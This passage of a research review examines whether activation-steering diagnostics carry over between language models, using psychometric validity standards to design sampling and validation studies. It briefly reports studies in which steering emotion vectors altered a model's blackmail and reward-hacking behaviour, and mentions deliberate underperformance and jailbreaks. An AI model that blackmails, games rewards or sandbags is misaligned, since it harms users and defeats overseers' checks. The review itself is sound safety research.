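*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at many steering strengths. Both models reached about the same peak effect, averaged over about ten behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. However, positive steering helped up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger. Ali and colleagues varied the layer but not the strength, so a larger model that needed stronger steering would have looked harder to steer. This could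 explain the disagreement, although the two studies also used different generations of Llama.

The same steering strength can change the activations of two models by very different proportions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer, and compares layers by relative depth. Without such conversions, we can't tell from Billa's steering effects or Khan and colleagues' α* which of two models is easier to steer.

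Even when a study tests many steering strengths, its conclusion about model size can depend on the measure. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering, since the 70-billion-parameter model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. But their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, suggest the opposite. With vectors built from 89 examples and a strength of 2, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell by 8.4%, while the smaller model's rose by 3.7%. Neither model responded clearly to steering on realistic user questions that differed from the examples used to build the vectors.

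Two newer studies also have mixed results. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) scores steering jointly on its success and the coherence and diversity of the text. OLMo-7B did significantly better than OLMo-32B in eight of 16 combinations of dataset and method, and significantly worse in two. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched the output between English and Chinese in models from four families, spanning about a tenfold range of sizes. Steering worked in all of them, but the best layers to steer differed substantially between models.

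Larger models may also react to steering in ways that small ones rarely do. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models, so tests on small models would rarely show whether this behavior makes a diagnostic fail.

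### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest set of concepts steered in a leading commercial model. According to Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), they generated 205,200 short stories, each about one emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors differ mainly along two dimensions, which correspond roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and how aroused the person feels.

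*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and its rate of misaligned behaviour. The experiments included blackmail and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. This is good evidence that difference-of-means steering still works in a far more capable model than Billa's and on behaviours that matter for safety.

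The study covers one model and did not test whether scores calibrated on small models predict which emotions steer best, so it doesn't show that a diagnostic carries over between models. The 171 emotions are also far from independent. In Hollowell's replication on the open model Gemma-2-27B, the 20 strongest activations for each of 16 fear-related vectors, 320 in total, occurred at only 72 places in the test text.

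Hollowell reproduced in Gemma much of the geometry of emotions found in Claude. The first dimension explains 26.7% of the variance in Gemma, compared with about 27% in Claude, and correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81. The second dimension matches human ratings of arousal almost equally well in both models, but in Gemma the match depends on how many emotions are included. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.43, and in two out of three subsets arousal no longer matched the second dimension best. Another group's weak result for arousal, which looked like a difference between models, may therefore only reflect its shorter list of 27 emotions.

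Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar steering effects, and Hollowell did not steer the model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a comparable arrangement of emotions in three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But some of this structure is present in the words themselves. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context, to reproduce much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded from activations. Models could therefore represent similar relationships between emotions because they learned from similar text, yet use that information differently.

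### What should be the same in two models

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) starts from the idea that a claim about one model can hold for another in some respects but not in others. It distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond: they may perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have a similar geometry.

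Trott tested two of these on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at about the same time in all models, after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their location varied. Even among runs of the 14-million-parameter model, which differ only in their random seed, the heads formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. These are very simple components in very small models, so the result mainly shows that one kind of correspondence can hold without the other.

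The distinction clarifies what a cross-model study of steering diagnostics has to test. Billa's claim that concepts with high A_lin steer well is functional, and it could hold even if the best layers differ between models. A recommendation to steer at layer 20, or at two thirds of a model's depth, is positional and needs its own evidence. The results on language steering support functional transfer much more than positional transfer.

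Trott also considers the objection that researchers don't need to generalise across models because they could apply automated tools to every new one. They could do this for the diagnostic, which takes little compute. But they would still need to validate it, because the criterion requires steering experiments on the new model or evidence that results from other models apply. The available models are also not a representative sample of possible ones, since developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

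### Validity generalisation and local validation

Personnel psychologists faced the same choice with employment tests. Until the 1970s, many believed that a test's validity depended on the particular workplace, because correlations between test scores and job performance varied widely across studies of similar jobs. They therefore recommended local validation, in which each employer checks the test on its own workers. In 1977, Schmidt and Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples, restricted ranges and unreliable ratings rather than real differences between workplaces. Their method, validity generalisation, estimates how much the correlations would vary because of these artefacts alone. If the artefacts explain most of the variation, an employer can rely on earlier studies.

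For sampling error, the expected variance of the correlations is approximately

(1 − r̄²)² / (n − 1),

where r̄ is the average correlation and n the typical sample size. Critics replied that the method can easily miss real differences when there are few studies, and that its results depend on assumed values for the other artefacts.

Schmidt and Hunter's formula would be falsely reassuring if applied to Billa's five main models. The correlations for the controlled families are 0.86, 0.86, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.91. Their standard deviation is about 0.02, less than the roughly 0.05 expected from sampling error alone, so validity appears to generalise perfectly. However, the formula assumes that each study has its own sample of workers, whereas these models are all tested on the same families. An unusual selection of families therefore shifts all five correlations together and doesn't show up as variation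 between them.

Khan and colleagues' results suit the method better, because each model has its own features. Including features that never reached the threshold, the correlations are −0.21 and −0.52 at layer 20 of the two Gemma models, −0.19 at layer 15 of Llama and +0.28 at layer 18 of Qwen. Sampling error accounts for about 12% of their variance. The average is −0.14, and the estimated standard deviation of the true correlations is 0.22, so a new model could plausibly have a correlation of either sign. Four models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results suggest that neighbour density needs to be validated on each model where it is used.

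A study of a few concepts in a new model is imprecise, so it can help to combine it with earlier results, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the average correlation in earlier models is 0.88, and a team finds 0.50 over eight concepts in a new model. If the true correlations in 95% of models lie between 0.66 and 0.96, the combined estimate is 0.81. If that range is instead −0.53 to almost 1, the estimate is 0.60. The right estimate depends on how much the diagnostic's validity varies between models. Nobody has yet measured this variation for A_lin using a separate sample of concepts in each model.

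## What predictive validity standards would require

Employers can consult written standards on the evidence a hiring test needs. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* come from three American organisations, which represent educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). The 2014 edition is current, but *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names a committee to revise it, and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still inviting their members to comment. The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), deal specifically with hiring. Their fifth edition, which APA approved in 2018, follows the 2014 *Standards*. Most of the requirements in both documents carry over to interpretability diagnostics, although neither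 covers the insides of neural networks.

### What the testing standards require

According to the *Standards*, validity evidence supports one interpretation of a test's scores for one use, so it is incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test". A new use needs its own evidence. For example, a mathematics test may be good for placing students in courses, but that doesn't justify using it to evaluate their teachers.

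Billa recommends using A_lin to choose a layer, to predict whether a concept will steer, and to decide between difference-of-means steering and a more sophisticated method. The evidence for these uses differs. The third use resembles assigning patients to treatments. For such uses, the *Standards* require evidence that people with different scores benefit from different treatments. Evidence that the test predicts how well one treatment works is not enough. For A_lin, this means trying both steering methods on high-scoring and low-scoring concepts. Billa predicts that SAE features will help most where A_lin is low but a nonlinear probe can recover the answer, and leaves testing this to future work.

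The *Standards* also require test developers to define the population the test is meant for, describe the sample in enough detail for readers to compare the two, and report missing data. In Billa's study, reporting missing data would include explaining why "edible versus inedible" has no steering result.

The criterion has to be relevant, reliable and separate from the test. Personnel psychologists call a criterion contaminated if something irrelevant to job performance affects it, for instance if supervisors know the test scores of the workers they rate. A steering study has this problem if the person who judges borderline outputs knows which concepts scored high. Using the same prompts for the diagnostic and the steering test also contaminates the criterion.

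When people will use a test to make predictions, a predictive study preserves the conditions of the real decision better than a concurrent one does. For an interpretability diagnostic, the researcher must commit to a prediction before anyone knows how the concept steers. The steering test can follow immediately, because the model's weights don't change during testing. A delay would matter only if a team wants to compute the score on one version of a model and steer a later version.

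If researchers choose a threshold or combine several scores to fit their data, the *Standards* call for cross-validation, which means checking the result on cases that weren't used to make the choice. Under the *Standards*, a correlation is also not enough to support a claim that a certain score predicts success. Readers need to know how much the outcome varies at each score, which a study of extreme cases usually can't show.

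In validity generalisation, results from elsewhere can replace a local study if they are numerous, represent the new situation and agree once statistical artefacts are removed. Otherwise local evidence counts for more. Under the *Standards*, developers have to support the uses they recommend, and users who apply a test in other ways have to justify doing so. A safety team that applies A_lin or a substitute for it to deception would therefore have to supply the evidence itself.

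### From activations to a decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as evaluating an argument. The researcher writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the test to a decision, then checks whether each is plausible. *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”* (Brennan, 2013) names four kinds of inference: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

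For a steering diagnostic, scoring turns the activations into a number. This goes wrong if the code looks for the wrong token, as Billa's first version did for digits in Mistral-7B. Generalisation uses the score on these prompts to estimate the concept's average score over all suitable prompts. Extrapolation uses that average to predict the effect of steering on a concept nobody has steered. The decision is what the team does next, such as steering the model or retraining it.

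Strong evidence for one inference doesn't make up for missing evidence for another. Billa's 176 prompts per family help with generalisation over prompts, but extrapolation to deception still depends on a single low-scoring family, "dangerous versus safe".

Kane adds that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use based on it, because the consequences of the use also matter. Even if low scores reliably correlate with weak steering, a team that abandons every low-scoring concept could still be wrong to do so if better prompts would have raised both the score and the steering effect. To justify abandoning these concepts, the team would need to know what happens when someone keeps working on them.

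### A study plan for a steering diagnostic

Suppose a safety team runs a chatbot and regularly wants to strengthen or suppress some behaviour. If a diagnostic exceeds a threshold, the team will steer the model. Otherwise, it will retrain the model, which costs more. The team records this intended use, the model version and the type of steering vector. It counts steering as successful if the behaviour's frequency changes by at least 20 percentage points in the intended direction and the share of coherent answers falls by no more than five points. The diagnostic is a signal-to-noise ratio like that of Bhattarai and Alhanai, because A_lin isn't defined for most chatbot behaviours.

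The team then writes a sampling frame, which is a list of everything it might want to steer. It collects entries from users' requests, published lists of traits and styles, safety policies and incident reports. Two people independently group nearly identical entries, such as praising the user's question and praising the user's writing, into concept families. The team samples whole families and picks one behaviour from each at random, so that close relatives of a test concept can't appear among the concepts used to tune the diagnostic.

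In this example, the frame has four strata, with 300 families each of topics, writing styles and character traits, but only 20 of safety-critical behaviours.

The team draws 15 families from each of the three large strata for development. On these 45 families it can try any score, layer, steering strength or threshold. A small generalisability study on the same families shows how many prompts and judges the team needs. The team then freezes every choice. Before anyone steers the model towards any of the remaining families, the team computes the diagnostic for all of them and deposits the scores with a third party, together with a yes-or-no prediction for each family.

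Billa calibrated the thresholds on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-2.8B and validated them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two larger models were new, but the concept families were nearly the same, so the validation did not test the thresholds on new concepts. Such a test can matter, because the predictor in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* was clearly less accurate on new concepts than on familiar ones.

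Because the diagnostic takes little computation, the team can use its scores to choose which steering experiments to run. From each large stratum, the team randomly draws 30 families that the diagnostic approved and 15 that it rejected. It also tests all 20 safety-critical behaviours, for a total of 155 steering tests. This is realistic, since *When is Your LLM Steerable?* steered 150 concepts in each of three models. The judges evaluate the results without seeing the diagnostic scores.

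This design works well for estimating error rates but is less efficient for estimating the correlation. Suppose the diagnostic approves 57 of the 285 remaining families in a stratum. Each approved family in the sample then represents 1.9 families in the frame, and each rejected one represents 15.2. To estimate the correlation for the whole stratum, the team has to weight the families by these numbers. Because the weights are so unequal, the 45 sampled families give an estimate only about as precise as 23 equally weighted ones would.

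The team reports errors separately for each stratum, including rejected families for which steering would have worked. Suppose four of the 90 approved families in the large strata fail, and all four are character traits. Pooling all 90 gives a failure rate of 4%, with an upper limit of 10%. For character traits alone, the rate is 13%, with an upper limit of 28%. A team that wants to suppress flattery would underestimate the risk of failure if it relied on the pooled figures.

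The report should also compare the diagnostic with a simple rule that ignores it, such as predicting the average result for the stratum. If steering nearly always works for writing styles and rarely works for character traits, the team could make good decisions without computing any score.

### How many concepts the study needs

The number of concepts needed depends on the claim. For correlations, Fisher's formula gives the sample size at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reaches a chosen value. If the observed correlation is 0.90, 14 independent concepts are enough to put the lower end at 0.70. If the observed correlation is 0.60, it takes 56 to put the lower end at 0.40.

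These figures assume an observed correlation of exactly 0.90 or 0.60. If the true correlation is 0.90, roughly half of studies with 14 concepts will get a lower value and miss the target. An 80% chance of reaching it requires 25 concepts.

| Claim | Independent concepts needed |
|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.70, if the study observes 0.90 | 14 |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success if the true value is 0.90 | 25 |
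| Correlation above 0.40, if the study observes 0.60 | 56 |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success if the true value is 0.60 | 112 |
| Failure rate below 10%, with no failures | 29 approved concepts |
| Failure rate below 10%, with one failure | 46 approved concepts |
| Failure rate below 5%, with no failures | 59 approved concepts |

Billa's set of about 24 families would be roughly enough to establish a high correlation if they had been drawn at random from a sampling frame. It would not be enough to establish a low failure rate, because only 12 of the families passed the diagnostic on Gemma-2-2B.

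A plan that allows no failures can also reject a good diagnostic. If the true failure rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no failures among 29 approved concepts is only 56%. With 46 concepts and one failure allowed, the chance of passing rises to 77%. The team has to choose between these rules before it sees the results.

In the study plan, if none of the 30 approved families in a stratum fails, the upper limit on that stratum's failure rate is 9.5%. For the limits in all three large strata to hold at once with 95% confidence, each rises to about 13%. If steering works for none of the 15 rejected families, up to 18% of rejected families could still be steerable. That may be acceptable if a wrong rejection only leads to some unnecessary retraining.

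### Whether concepts form a population

Researchers could construct a list of concepts to sample from, as test developers do for the tasks in a job. Lakens and colleagues would object that there is nothing to sample from because nobody can list all concepts, but jobs don't come with a natural list of tasks either. The *Standards* describe how test developers observe people at work, ask experts which tasks are important or frequent, and then draw a random or stratified sample of the highly rated tasks. The result applies to the job as the list describes it.

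A frame for steering can work the same way, though it will reflect the judgement of whoever wrote it. To measure how much that judgement affects the results, researchers can have a second team write a frame from the same statement of the intended use, without seeing the first. If the diagnostic fails on 5% of one frame and 25% of the other, a random sample from either would give false confidence. If the rates are similar, the choice of frame probably matters less.

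A deeper version of the objection is that human concepts may not correspond to units inside the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that interpretability lacks true concept labels and argue that researchers can discover only the distinctions that their data or experiments bring out. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, a method may recover a single direction that mixes them, even though the frame lists them as separate concepts.

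This is a serious problem for a study of what a model represents, but it matters less for predicting whether steering will work, because people choose steering targets in human terms. If the vector for positive sentiment also changes the topic, the study should record that as a side effect or a failure. The concept still belongs in the sampling frame as long as practitioners would want to steer it.

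### Testing safety-critical behaviours one by one

If a team is studying a single model and only 20 behaviours are safety-critical, it is simpler to steer the model towards or away from each one and measure the effect than to predict it. Once the team has measured the effect on every behaviour it cares about, it doesn't need a predictive score.

Testing most of the 20 concepts can still leave a failure undetected. Suppose steering fails for exactly one of them, and the team tests 15 chosen at random. There is a 25% chance that the failing concept is among the five left untested. If the team left those five out because they were hard to test, the chance could be much higher.

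The diagnostic becomes useful again when the model changes often or when steering tests take a long time, as they do for agents that work for hours. A team could test all 20 behaviours on one version and then use the diagnostic to decide which to retest on the next. To validate that use, the team would need results from several versions showing that a change in the score predicts a change in steerability.

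A list of 20 behaviours may also leave some out. Deception alone includes false statements, misleading omissions and deliberate underperformance, and a single entry called "deception" would hide any differences between them. For these behaviours, the main difficulty is measuring the criterion. Adding more concepts to the study doesn't solve this, because a team can't count failures to suppress lies that it doesn't recognise.

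### Generalising from a mechanism

Engineers can use known mechanics to calculate whether a new bridge will hold, without load-testing a random sample of possible bridges. If researchers knew why a diagnostic predicts steering, they might similarly be able to work out whether it will do so for a new concept.

Billa proposes such an explanation. Let C be the model's output step, which turns an activation h into a score for every token. If C is roughly linear, adding a steering vector d gives

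C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

The effect of steering then depends on whether C(d) gives the target word a high score. In three models, that score correlates with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. A_lin, which doesn't use d, correlates slightly better, at 0.86 to 0.90. This is odd if C(d) is the direct cause. Billa attributes it to A_lin capturing how the concept as a whole is organised in the model's output.

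The approximation also leaves something out. Billa's models rescale each activation by its length before computing the token scores, so C(d) stays the same if d becomes twice as long. With this rescaling, the exact relation is

C(h + d) = (‖h‖ / ‖h + d‖) · C(h) + (‖d‖ / ‖h + d‖) · C(d),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. A vector a tenth as long as the activation, and at right angles to it, contributes only about a tenth of C(d). Two concepts with equally well-aligned vectors can therefore steer very differently if one vector is longer, which may be part of the reason why C(d) alone predicts less well than A_lin.

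The starting probability matters too. If steering raises the target's score by δ relative to all other tokens, its probability changes from p to

p · e^δ / (1 − p + p · e^δ).

For δ = 2, the probability rises by 0.006 if it starts at 0.001, by 0.06 if it starts at 0.01, by 0.45 if it starts at 0.2, and by only 0.085 if it starts at 0.9. The same push can look like a failure or a great success, and A_lin doesn't separate these cases, but Billa suggests combining A_lin with a check of the starting probability.

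If researchers add a vector just before the output step, they can measure every quantity in these formulas without sampling concepts. They can calculate the effect for "north versus south" directly, so a random sample would only check the code. If they add the vector at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform it, and the formulas no longer give its effect. Nadaf's vectors, which get a model to compute an answer that the logit lens can't yet decode, show how far the actual effect can differ from the calculated one.

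The mechanism is even less useful for deception, because there is no single target word whose score C(d) should raise. For refusal, Billa used a separability score instead of A_lin, and it correlates with steering at 0.945. But this correlation covers only one concept, so it can't show which concepts can be steered. The results of Billa's trained probe also show that separability is not the same as output alignment.

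### What causal assumptions would have to show

Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that causal assumptions determine which interpretability findings generalise. They distinguish three levels of questions, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational question about refusal is whether certain activations predict that the model will refuse. An interventional question is whether changing those activations changes how often it refuses. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level.

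On this view, a successful steering experiment shows that a vector can control the output, but not that the vector corresponds to a variable the model uses. The vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that exists only for the tested prompts.

A validated diagnostic has to predict the result of an intervention from a score based on observation. Researchers have both the score and the intervention result for the tested concepts, but only the score for a new concept, so they need a justification for inferring the result from the score. Random sampling justifies this inference on average for concepts in the sampling frame. A causal assumption could justify it for a particular concept outside the frame, if researchers can check that the assumption holds there.

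For Joshi and colleagues, the main advantage of stating assumptions is that a researcher then knows what to verify and which failure to expect if an assumption doesn't hold. They are arguing against a pragmatic school of interpretability, which judges methods by their success on well-chosen test tasks. In their view, success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal.

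Their case is convincing as a criticism of overconfident wording. In a pilot study, they examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence allows. That count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and the paper acknowledges that some researchers may use them loosely.

As an alternative to sampling, the approach is still mostly a research programme. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether causal criteria can predict which prompts a model edit will generalise to before the edit is made. They also write that theoretical guarantees hold regardless of model size. That is true only where the theory's assumptions hold, and checking them in a larger model takes experiments on that model.

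Even a partial understanding of the mechanism can improve the study plan. Billa's account implies that A_lin should work best for late layers and one-word answers, and should mislead when the starting probability is extreme or later layers do most of the computation. A team could stratify its study by these conditions and register where it expects the diagnostic to fail. If it fails only there, the team has a reason to trust it for a new concept that meets the favourable conditions. Testing fifty more randomly chosen concepts without such predictions would give a more precise average, but it wouldn't show when to trust the diagnostic for a new concept.

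### Whether psychometric models fit neural networks

Psychometricians developed their methods for people, who are separate individuals, but concepts in one model share the same weights, and two models may have learned from much the same text. Many psychometric models also assume that a few stable traits explain the answers to many questions. Nobody has shown that steerability is such a trait, and it may not be, since it depends on the layer, the vector and the definition of success.

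However, the study plan needs few of these assumptions. The limits on failure rates follow from random sampling and counting, whatever happens inside the model. Held-out families and frozen thresholds protect against the same mistakes in any field. The assumptions matter more when researchers correct a correlation for noise or estimate variance components from a few conditions. If they also report the uncorrected result, as the *Standards* require, readers who reject the assumptions can still use it.

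Neural networks also permit tests that are impossible with people. Some psychometricians hold that a test is valid only if differences in the attribute it is meant to measure cause differences in the scores. Researchers can rarely change a human trait to see whether the scores change too. In a model, they can remove a feature, restore it, and repeat the same prompt with no carryover from the first attempt. A diagnostic for deception could be tested on copies of a model that differ only in whether they learned to deceive, provided someone can establish that this is the only difference.

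Researchers have begun to apply validity frameworks to AI evaluation, mostly to tests of behaviour. Examples from 2026 are *Measurement Without Validity*, the comparison of 25 models' questionnaire answers with observers' ratings, and Kishore's simulated panels of judges. Van der Ben and colleagues' reliability estimates for SAE feature scores are a rare example concerning a model's internals. This work covers the scoring and generalisation steps of Kane's argument better than the extrapolation and decision steps. For those two steps, a team still needs outcomes on concepts that nobody used to develop the score.
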